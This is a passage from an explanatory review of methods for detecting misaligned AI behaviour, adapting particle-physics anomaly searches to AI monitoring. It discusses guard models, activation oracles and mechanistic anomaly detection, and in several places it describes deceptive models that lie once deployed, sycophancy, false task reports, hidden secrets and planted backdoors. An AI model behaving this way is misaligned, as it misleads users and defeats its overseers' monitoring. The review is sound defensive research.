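The written rules deliberately left out the usual safety categories, but training on these rules still gave about 70% of the improvement on WildGuard that training directly on safety data gave. This is encouraging for detecting failures that a developer can describe but has no examples of. Training on safety data helped much less with the unseen rules.

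Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) moved from chatbots to agents that use tools in *AdaGuard*. Some of their examples pair the same agent actions with different policies, so that sending a particular document is a violation under one policy and allowed under the other. A detector that ignores the policy can't get both right. These pairs serve much the same purpose as the random masses that Baldi and colleagues gave to background events.

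Their results show how several detectors did on both sets of rules. About half the cases in each test are violations, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy on chatbot rules (*DynaGuard* test) | Accuracy on agent rules (*AdaGuard* test) |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 51.9% | 58.9% |

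Both specialised guards did better on the test that came with their own training data. A harder test may explain part of DynaGuard's drop, since GPT-5.2 also did worse on the agent rules. But AdaGuard lost almost 13 points on the test where GPT-5.2 did better. Qwen3Guard also received each policy, but it was trained on fixed categories of harm and caught only about 2% of the violations in the chatbot test, so a detector may take the hypothesis as an input and barely use it.

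Text-conditioned detectors can also be less sensitive to failures that developers already know about. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one fixed policy with 14 categories of harm and compared it with other models, most of which were given the same policy in a prompt. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the best of the other models caught 66.1% and 65.7%. In the collider test, by contrast, the parameterised network matched the dedicated one.

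Much of this gap seems to come from how prompted reasoning models assign scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched the dedicated classifier's F1 on requests (88.5 against 88.8) but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. Prompted reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discards many real cases along with the false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues ran the comparison on their own benchmark, which follows the policy their classifier had learned. On public benchmarks filtered to fit that policy, the best general-purpose reasoning model had a slightly higher F1 than the classifier. Training a text-conditioned detector to give graded scores might close some of the gap.

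### Asking questions about activations

The hypothesis can also be a question about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer such questions. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by a question in plain English. At an early layer, the researchers add the monitored model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. The oracle then answers the question as if the activations were part of its prompt.

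Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of fairly ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a system prompt, judging whether a statement is true, and predicting nearby text. They then tested it on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. Some of the tested models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The most varied training data gave the best result in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test.

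An oracle can also answer a question that doesn't name any failure. Karvonen and colleagues gave it the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" From its answers, an auditing agent could typically identify the subject of the bad advice, such as risky finance. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. Most of the fine-tuned models behaved normally outside that subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

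Of these text-based methods, this one comes closest to working without a hypothesis, but it produces a description instead of a score. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low. A yes-or-no question is easier to turn into a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then comparing the oracle's raw scores for the two words. The researchers ask with the options in both orders and average the results, because the order can affect the answer.

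Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it worse at recovering what that model hides. They fine-tuned models to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on different models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, but the oracle didn't report it. One plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question. A developer who suspects that a model has acquired a hidden goal may therefore do better with an oracle trained on an earlier version of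 the model.

### Why a description is not a coordinate

Baldi and colleagues could expect their network to fill the gaps because a mass of 750 GeV lies between 500 and 1,000 GeV, and the measurements change smoothly across that range. For misalignment, nobody can say what lies halfway between flattery and sabotage, or whether deliberate underperformance falls within the range of failures a detector has seen. So when a detector handles an unseen rule well, there is no way to tell whether it interpolated between similar rules or did something harder. Anzalone and colleagues showed how much this difference can matter even when the hypothesis is a single number.

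A text-conditioned detector relies instead on the word meanings that its language model learned in its original training. This lets it apply rules that nobody has simulated, which a network conditioned only on a mass cannot do. But the difference in wording between two rules is an unreliable guide to their difference in meaning. Adding "not" to a rule barely changes the text but reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase changes the text and keeps the meaning.

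*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether language models that judge agents' behaviour respond to a policy's meaning or its wording. The researchers rewrote policies, and three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. The researchers also ran each original policy several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. On four small models, rewrites with the same meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. For three of the four, the most disruptive rewrite only moved the exceptions to a separate section at the front. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction.

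Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. That seems too harsh, because the judges' response to meaningful changes was much larger and more consistent. A much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes under the equivalent rewrites. Still, rewording a policy might change the result, unlike writing 750 GeV as 0.75 TeV in physics, so a developer has to check.

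The harder problem is writing the description. To look for a failure nobody has thought of, a developer can ask a broad question, such as whether the model did anything its developers would object to, or scan a long list of specific questions. If the list has 100 independent questions, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% for each question. A detector whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 may have no usable threshold that strict.

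## Searching for single cases that look unlike normal behaviour

Outlier detection uses only examples of ordinary behaviour, which a developer can collect even without being able to describe the failure. It estimates the background distribution $p_b$ from them and flags a case $z$ when $p_b(z)$ is low, meaning that ordinary behaviour rarely produces anything like $z$.

Searching for outliers still implicitly assumes a hypothesis about the failure. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector for a known failure ranks cases by $p_s(z)/p_b(z)$. If $p_s$ is the same everywhere, this ranking runs from lowest background density to highest. An outlier detector is therefore the best detector for a failure that is spread evenly over all possible cases. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, ranking by low density is the same as the chi-square test, which caught 5% of misaligned transcripts when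 a correctly aimed detector caught 75%.

### Three outlier scores

Density is hard to estimate when each case consists of thousands of numbers, so researchers mostly use simpler scores that should rise as density falls.

For activations, the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector over ordinary transcripts and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, the distance is

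$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.8\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.19}$$

Transcript A is at (2, 2) and transcript B is at (1, −1). B is closer to the average in ordinary distance (1.4 against 2.8), but its Mahalanobis distance is 4.5, compared with 2.1 for A. About 12% of ordinary transcripts are at least as far out as A, and only about one in 22,000 is as far out as B. A detector allowed to flag 1% of ordinary transcripts has a threshold of 3.03, so it flags B and passes A. B's combination of activations is unusual, although neither activation is odd by itself.

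An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the original. Researchers train it on ordinary cases and use the reconstruction error, $\|\text{AE}(z)-z\|^2$, as the outlier score. For the two activations above, the best linear autoencoder that can store only one number stores their average and outputs it twice. It rebuilds A perfectly but turns B into (0, 0), which gives an error of 2. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, explain that an autoencoder compresses best when it uses its limited capacity on common cases, so the error is an indirect estimate of density. This estimate can be poor. A transcript at (10, 10) also has an error of zero, although its Mahalanobis distance is 10.3 and ordinary transcripts essentially never fall there.

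Perplexity is a score for text. A language model gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability based on the text before it. For a text of $n$ pieces, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 have a perplexity of 9.3, as if the model had been choosing among about nine equally likely words. Perplexity takes little compute, but it only measures how surprising the wording is. An assistant that falsely reports adding "buy groceries" to a list uses the same words as one that did add it, so its message would probably have ordinary perplexity.

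### The outliers depend on the coordinates

The main objection to density scores is that density depends on how the data are written down. Suppose the durations of an agent's tasks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so that a task of $x$ minutes has density $e^{-x}$. Density falls as tasks get longer, so the 1% of tasks with the lowest density are those that take more than 4.6 minutes.

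Another developer records the logarithm of the time, $y = \ln x$, which is common for quantities with a wide range. A change of variables changes the density by a factor that depends on how much it stretches the axis at each point:

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right| = x\,e^{-x}$$

This density peaks at one minute and falls on both sides. The lowest-density 1% now consists of tasks longer than about 6.6 minutes and tasks shorter than about half a second. The very short tasks make up 87% of the flagged cases, though they were among the most normal on the original scale. Although both developers have the same data and a perfect density model, their lists share only about one case in eight.

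Kasieczka and colleagues found nearly as much disagreement on simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics. They estimated the density of ordinary events from the masses of the two main jets, and again from the logarithms of those masses. The two lists of the 1% most anomalous events agreed on only about 20% of events. In a toy example with bell-shaped data, one change of coordinates made an autoencoder and a density model useless, and another made them rate the signal as more normal than the background.

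Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that there is almost no limit to this. Choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, and define a new coordinate by

$$z = \int_0^{x} \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The new axis stretches by a factor of $p_X/s$ at each point, so the density there becomes $p_X$ divided by $p_X/s$, which is $s$. A suitable choice of coordinates can therefore produce any ranking of outliers. This also works in many dimensions, by changing only one of them. Le Lan and Dinh also proved that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal case and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

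Likelihood ratios don't have this problem, because changing coordinates multiplies $p_s$ and $p_b$ by the same factor, which cancels. Using an outlier score implicitly assumes a $p_s$ that is flat in the developer's chosen coordinates, so choosing between minutes and log-minutes means choosing a hypothesis about what failures look like. Janssen similarly found that every general-purpose test favours some directions.

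The objection affects some scores more than others. Shifting, rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but nonlinear transformations do. Each layer of a language model applies a nonlinear transformation to the one before, so choosing which layer to monitor also means choosing coordinates. The formula above doesn't apply directly to text, because text consists of discrete symbols. But Le Lan and Dinh note that the way a model divides text into pieces, and even the choice of language, introduces a similar arbitrariness.

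### Why good density models miss obvious anomalies

Image models can give higher densities to unfamiliar inputs than to the kind of data they were trained on, which is a well-known problem. Normalising flows are neural networks that compute a density explicitly, and one trained on pictures of clothing gives higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute this to flows learning correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are not specific to clothing.

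*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers a different explanation. In many dimensions, the point of highest density may be nothing like a typical case. In the 100-dimensional example, density is highest where all the numbers are zero, but the sum of squares for an ordinary transcript is around 100 and practically never near zero. The paper proposes flagging cases with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This caught many of the anomalies that flagging only low density had missed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one density model to another.

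Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to estimation error instead. They argue that a perfect model of clothing images should give digits a density of zero, because nobody would expect to draw a digit from that distribution, however many samples they took. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of this argument, because even slight random noise in the pixels would make the two distributions overlap.

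Much of this dispute may not matter for misalignment. A transcript of a lie can match an honest transcript word for word, so the distributions of lying and honest transcripts overlap. Zhang and colleagues proved that when distributions overlap, no test can separate single cases perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the background distribution.

They also proved that every outlier score is useless against some failures. A score reduces each case to one number, and many different cases share the same number. A failure can therefore produce only some of the cases at each score, yet produce each score as often as ordinary behaviour does. The share of such failures above any threshold then equals the share of ordinary cases above it, so recall equals the false-positive rate. If the score is perplexity, the failure's transcripts would have the same distribution of perplexity as ordinary transcripts.

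### Autoencoders at the collider

Physicists have tested outlier scores more thoroughly than AI researchers have. In *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, Fraser, Homiller and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on about 550,000 simulated images of ordinary jets, then tested them on jets from top quarks and W bosons, known particles that stood in for something new.

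| Detector | AUROC, top-quark jets | AUROC, W jets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the signal | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Best autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.65 |

A classifier trained on W jets can recognise them easily, but they don't look unusual. This may be partly because they are simple images, which an autoencoder can easily reconstruct. On average, about ten pixels carry a noticeable share of the momentum in both W jets and ordinary jets, compared with 13 or 14 in top-quark jets.

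The more serious difficulty was choosing the settings. Fraser and colleagues varied the network's depth, the way it measured reconstruction error and a parameter that controls how regular the compressed representation has to be. The best settings for detecting W jets were the worst for top-quark jets. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out ordinary jets didn't work either, because the shallowest network had the lowest loss and was consistently the worst detector. Training rewards the network for describing ordinary jets accurately, which is a different task from separating them from other jets.

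Abreu de Souza, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection*, call such choices untunable hyperparameters, because nobody can tune them without examples of the signal. They compared an autoencoder with three other outlier detectors:

- a histogram method, which adds up how rare each measurement is by itself
- an isolation forest, which counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an event from the rest
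- a network that maps ordinary events close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it

They trained all four only on simulated Standard Model events and tested them on six possible signals. The settings they could not tune were the number of histogram bins, the number of trees in the forest and the size of the compressed representation in the two networks.

AUROC hardly changed with these settings. Increasing the autoencoder's capacity steadily improved its reconstruction of the background but not its detection of signals. For most signals, the detectors did about as well as the single most informative measurement, and seldom better. That result is still useful, because the most informative measurement depends on the signal, and the detectors were given no information about which measurement that was.

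This looks more encouraging than the results of Fraser and colleagues, but AUROC depends little on the few most extreme events, which matter most in a search. Abreu de Souza and colleagues also tested whether a whole sample containing some signal differed from pure background, using a statistic that is sensitive to extreme scores. In this test, the strength of the evidence varied considerably with the setting, and no setting was best overall. They suggest combining detectors with many different settings, since a physicist can't know which setting to trust. They also found that different methods flagged different events as anomalous.

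Experiments now use these methods on real collisions. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026) lists three searches that used autoencoders, one at CMS and two at ATLAS, another of the collider's large experiments. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) applies a normalising flow to CMS data and argues that the LHC Olympics showed such methods to be a reliable first pass. That seems fair if a first pass means choosing events for closer study. Real data have no labels, so researchers can't measure how much such a search missed.

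### Looking for unusual reasons

The scores so far mark a case as suspicious when its data are unusual. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano proposed looking instead for outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. He called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

His example is an AI system that predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. It usually predicts that a diamond will stay on screen, because the diamond will stay in the vault. If a robber plans to replace the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video, the system makes the same prediction, but this time the prediction depends on the robber's skill. A detector that examined only the output would find nothing odd, because the predicted pictures look normal.

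Developers first collect trusted cases in which they know that the diamond stayed put. They then look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. For each new case, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the output. Because the method tests how the model processes an input, it can flag an ordinary input that the model handles in a new way and pass a strange one that it handles as usual.

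Christiano hoped the method could catch a deceptive model. Such a model might answer honestly during training because it expects honesty to help it survive, and then lie once deployed. Its lies would depend on its strategy instead of its beliefs about the world, so they would come from a different mechanism than its honest answers, even if both used the same parts of the network. Developers who caught the first strategic lie could shut the model down and retrain it, although ARC acknowledges that this might be too late when the stakes are high.

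The second step is difficult because ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and thought that finding explanations for a large model might be impossible. So most experiments instead treat activations as a record of the processing and apply ordinary outlier scores to them, which brings back the problem of choosing coordinates.

### Tests on quirky language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this shortcut on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text. The detectors had to learn from Alice cases alone and then recognise Bob cases.

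In an earlier version of these datasets, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name was Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice character's names, and tested them on hard questions with new names. This made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on many, so the detectors had probably relied partly on the name before.

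They tried seven main kinds of feature. For each kind, the table gives the best outlier score's average AUROC over tasks, with a dash where they reported no result.

| Feature | What it measures | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers computed in each layer | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | How much removing parts of the model would change its answer | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift | How much internal changes would mislead a probe that predicts the answer | 0.85 | 0.74 |
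| Misconception probe | Resemblance to common false beliefs | 0.64 | – |
| Rephrasing | How far the answer moves when the prompt changes | 0.51 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which of many learned features are active | – | 0.74 |
| Normalising flow | Activations reshaped to follow a simple distribution | – | 0.74 |

The misconception probe and the rephrasing test produce their own scores. For the other features, Johnston and colleagues mainly used the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case lies in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours do. For the sparse autoencoder, they also counted active features that had never been active in the trusted cases. For the normalising flow, they also tried the density itself, which is the most direct outlier score. Its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance on the same features.

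They also tested detectors that received the unlabelled test cases along with the trusted ones, and so could identify directions in which the test cases varied more. The best reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. A developer could use this approach to improve a detector gradually, but it can't catch a failure the first time it happens.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for the local outlier factor on activations, combined over layers:

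| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | Quirk not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | Quirk not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | Quirk not learned |

Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on three of these tasks, so there was nothing to detect. Leaving those tasks out raises the detector's average on Llama from 0.76 to 0.84. But Llama did learn the quirk on city populations and sentiment, where the detector was close to chance. City populations was an especially hard test because the right answer was always "true" for the trusted Alice questions and never "true" for the Alice questions in the test. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this shift.

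No detector worked across all models and tasks. On the sentence-implication task with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attribution features. On sentiment, it did better on activations, scoring 0.66 against 0.43 on attribution features. A developer without examples of the failure couldn't have known which features to use. Adding more detectors of the same type wouldn't help much, because their performance was closely correlated. Across tasks and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. The correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply joining the two kinds of feature didn't improve results.

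Mistral failed to learn the quirk on modular addition, but the local outlier factor still separated Bob cases from Alice cases with an AUROC of 0.999. It must have been responding mostly to something about the prompts, such as the type of name, rather than to faulty reasoning. Some of the near-perfect scores on other arithmetic tasks may have the same cause. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

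*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that does not use activations. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model predicts the right answers in trusted cases and how well it predicts its own original answer in the new case. If the cases rely on the same mechanism, these measurements should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the new case relies on an unusual mechanism.

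They tested this mainly on backdoors, behaviours that researchers plant in a model and activate with a secret trigger. On language models, AUROC was consistently 0.98 or higher, even when training had disguised the backdoor's activations well enough to defeat methods that read them. The detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried scored that high on only some tasks, although the tests were different. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour must depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal performance, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. This describes a planted backdoor well, but it is less clear that it describes a model that misbehaves by using the same planning and persuasion skills it needs for its normal work.

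### Unusual behaviour and misaligned behaviour

Even a perfect outlier detector would find unusual cases, which are not necessarily the misaligned ones that developers care about. If a user asks for help with a recipe in Faroese, a language with fewer than 100,000 speakers, the text and the activations may be unlike almost anything in the trusted set, so the detector would flag the conversation even though nothing is wrong with it.

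Sycophancy is the opposite case. A model that has learned to agree with its users may tell thousands of them a day that a mistaken calculation is correct. The wording is ordinary, and so is the mechanism, because the model also agrees with users throughout the conversations that the developer collected as examples of normal behaviour, so no single transcript stands out. Kasieczka and colleagues describe the same limit in physics, where an outlier search may never find a signal that lies among the most common background events, however many signal events there are. But if the model is more sycophantic than an earlier version, comparing large numbers of transcripts from the two may still reveal the change.

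## Comparing populations to find failures too faint to see one at a time

Suppose an older version of a model wrongly agrees with its users in 2% of conversations, and a newer version does so in 2.1%. Over a million conversations each, that makes 20,000 cases for the older version and 21,000 for the newer one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 200, so an increase of 1,000 is easy to detect, even though each conversation may look normal on its own.

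### Odd cases and odd collections

Nachman (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning*, contrasts a flying elephant with a watering hole that has more elephants than expected. A single flying elephant is enough to show that something is wrong, but noticing too many elephants requires knowing fairly precisely how many there usually are. Physicists call the second kind a collective anomaly and expect most new particles to produce it.

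Suppose 100 signal events lie among a million background events. The background count varies by about 1,000 by chance. Physicists call that typical variation one sigma, so the signal is 0.1 sigma, too small to notice. A selection that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.01% of the background would leave 30 signal events and about 100 background events. The background count would then vary by about 10, making the excess 3 sigma, which background alone would produce once or twice in a thousand tries. Physicists usually treat 3 sigma as evidence and 5 sigma as a discovery.

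Of the 130 selected events, 100 are still background, and we can't tell from the count which 30 are signal. An AI developer may be better off than a physicist, because a person can read 130 transcripts and may recognise some of the 30 failures.

This example takes the selection for granted. When the signal is unknown, there are no labelled examples from which to learn one.

### Learning from two unlabelled mixtures

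Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, showed that a classifier can learn the best selection without any labelled examples. It needs two samples that contain different shares of signal, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with $f_1$ the larger. The researcher labels each case only by the sample it came from and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the samples apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for that task is the ratio of the two samples' distributions. If $L$ is the likelihood ratio between signal and background, this is

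$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{f_1 L + (1-f_1)}{f_2 L + (1-f_2)}$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $L$ is $(f_1-f_2)/(f_2 L + 1 - f_2)^2$, which is always positive. The score therefore rises with $L$, so the best classifier for telling the samples apart is also the best detector for the signal. The researcher doesn't need to know $f_1$, $f_2$ or what the signal looks like.

In the earlier example, one phrase appeared in 30% of false reports and 0.1% of ordinary transcripts, and a second phrase appeared in 60% and 5%. The table gives the ratio of each phrase's frequency between the two samples when false reports make up 1% of the first sample and either 0% or 0.5% of the second.

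| Transcript contains | Likelihood ratio $L$ | Sample ratio, 1% against 0% | Sample ratio, 1% against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phrase | 300 | 3.99 | 1.60 |
| Second phrase | 12 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The order is the same in every column, but the differences shrink as the two shares get closer and as the signal gets rarer. With 100,000 transcripts in each sample and no false reports in the second, the first phrase appears about 399 times in the first sample and 100 times in the second. If only 0.01% of the first sample are false reports, the phrase appears about 103 times in the first sample and 100 times in the second. Chance alone produces differences of about 14, so a classifier can't learn anything useful from a difference of 3.

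Such a detector's recall therefore depends on how common the failure is, whereas a trained probe's recall for a given failure does not. If there is no signal, the classifier will probably fit some random difference between the samples, as Amram and colleagues point out.

Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on simulated jets from quarks and gluons. A network trained on two mixtures, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%, did about as well as one trained on pure, labelled samples. In a search for new particles, the signal would make up a far smaller share of the data. Metodiev and colleagues also warned that the method doesn't apply if one of the classes is missing from the data, as may be true of exotic new physics.

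### When the ordinary cases differ too

The proof assumes that signal cases look the same in both samples, and that background cases do too. Suppose a developer compares 100,000 conversations from August with 100,000 from September. The September sample contains ten false reports and the August sample contains none. School has also started, so homework questions have risen from 5% to 6% of conversations. The 1,000 extra homework questions are an excess of almost 10 sigma, so the classifier will learn to recognise homework questions. Amram and colleagues warn that this is the typical result, because anomalies are so rare that almost any difference in the background outweighs them.

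Physicists usually get their two samples from a bump hunt. A new particle would add a narrow bump, centred on its mass, to a smoothly falling spectrum of total masses. In a method called CWoLa Hunting (from "classification without labels"), the first sample contains events from a window of masses where the particle might be, and the second contains events from the sidebands on either side. A classifier learns to separate the two samples using other features, such as the masses of individual jets. Physicists then keep only the highest-scoring events and check whether a bump appears in the window. Nachman describes a simulation in which this raised the significance of an excess from 1.5 sigma to 7 sigma.

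The same procedure can create a bump even when there is no new particle. *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (Belis, Odagiu and Aarrestad, 2023) explains that if the features vary with the total mass, the classifier can use them to recognise the window. Suppose it keeps 1% of the background in the sidebands but 2% of the 10,000 background events in the window. Based on the sidebands, physicists would expect 100 events to pass in the window, but they would find 200. That excess would look like a 10-sigma discovery.

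Such biases can be hard to spot. For a recent search, ATLAS physicists trained a generative model on a small random part of their data so that any rare signal would be diluted. They then used the model to produce many artificial background samples. According to Amram and colleagues, this check revealed a significant bias at low masses that other checks had not fully exposed.

### Building a better comparison sample

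Hallin, Isaacson and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Anomalies Through Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)*, avoid comparing the window with its sidebands directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a normalising flow on the sidebands to learn how the background's features change with mass.
2. Use the flow to generate artificial background events at the masses inside the window.
3. Train a classifier to separate the real events in the window from the artificial ones.

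If the flow interpolates well, the only systematic difference left for the classifier to learn is the signal.

The test used simulated data with 772 signal events and 121,352 background events in the window, an excess of 2.2 sigma before any selection. CATHODE multiplied the significance by up to 14, compared with 11 for CWoLa Hunting. When two of the features were deliberately made to depend on the total mass, CWoLa Hunting failed completely, while CATHODE still multiplied the significance by about 10. On data without signal, CATHODE's selection produced no artificial bump. *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection* (2026), which applies CATHODE to pairs of photons, calls avoiding such bumps a critical requirement.

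Every method got worse as Hallin and colleagues reduced the signal. No anomaly detector reached 3 sigma once the signal fell below about 0.25% of the background, or roughly 300 signal events in the window. A classifier with a perfectly simulated background did no better than CATHODE, so the difficulty was having so few signal events to learn from. The test was also favourable to the detectors in some ways, since it used one kind of signal and a window centred on the right mass.

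The New Physics Learning Machine, from D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018), in *Learning New Physics from a Machine*, tests a whole sample at once. It compares the data with a large reference sample of expected background. A neural network $f_w$ with weights $w$ describes how the density of events might depart from the reference:

$$n_w(x) = n_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{f_w(x)}$$

Training finds the weights that fit the data best, and the test statistic compares that fit with the reference:

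$$t = 2\,\max_w \log \frac{\mathcal{L}(\text{data} \mid w)}{\mathcal{L}(\text{data} \mid \text{ref})}$$

This is Neyman and Pearson's best-fit approach, with a neural network in place of a list of hypotheses. A flexible network will always find some departure that improves the fit, so D'Agnolo and Wulzer repeat the training on many artificial samples that contain only background to measure how large $t$ gets by chance.

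One toy problem contained ten signal events and about 2,000 background events. The total count would have shown an excess of only about 0.2 sigma. But the signal formed a narrow peak where background was scarce, and the test typically found it at about 3.2 sigma. The trained network also shows where the data depart most from the reference, so physicists can look there.

This test needs a very accurate reference, because any error in the reference would look like a discovery. Amram and colleagues report that a newer version can allow for known uncertainties in the simulation, but that the method currently suits problems with relatively few measurements. For a language model, the reference would have to come from earlier transcripts or an earlier model.

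### A blind test and a search in real data

In all of these tests, the researchers knew what they had hidden. The LHC Olympics, mentioned earlier as a source of benchmark data, also included a blind competition. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes how contestants practised on labelled data and then received three "black boxes" of simulated collisions. The organisers varied the simulation settings between the boxes so that the background never exactly matched the practice data.

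| Box | Hidden signal | Blind results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 events in a million, from a particle with a mass of 3.8 TeV | Four of nine entries gave about the right mass |
| 2 | None | Four of five entries reported a new particle |
| 3 | 3,200 events from a 4.2 TeV particle that decays in two different ways | None of five entries found it, and four reported something else |

Even the successes in the first box need caution. Only one of the four also gave accurate values for the signal's other properties. Another used a classifier trained on the practice signal, which had the same structure as the hidden one, and the classifier's creator thought it might not have captured any real signal. A manual search picked out a bump that one of the simulation settings had created in the background.

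Two of the three entries closest to the true mass estimated a ratio between signal and background, which gives some support for comparing populations. The only CWoLa Hunting result came after the organisers revealed the answer, and it put the particle at 3.5 TeV. The false reports in the second box came from other kinds of methods, including outlier detectors, so they don't show how often classification without labels raises false alarms.

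The third box was hard partly because neither type of decay produced a significant excess by itself. A contestant had to combine the two, and few would have thought to do so after practising on a signal with only one type of decay. A misaligned model could be hard to detect for the same reason if it pursued one goal through several kinds of behaviour, each too rare to notice by itself.

In *Dijet resonance search with weak supervision using √s=13 TeV pp collisions* (2020), the ATLAS Collaboration reported the first search of this kind in real data. The physicists applied CWoLa Hunting to pairs of jets, using only the two jet masses as features. They examined six windows between 2.28 and 6.81 TeV and never applied a network to events it had been trained on. Otherwise, a network could memorise a chance cluster of events and then flag it as a signal.

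They found no significant excess. The largest deviation in any one place was 3.0 sigma, near 2.5 TeV, but some deviation is likely when a search covers so many places. The results as a whole were compatible with background.

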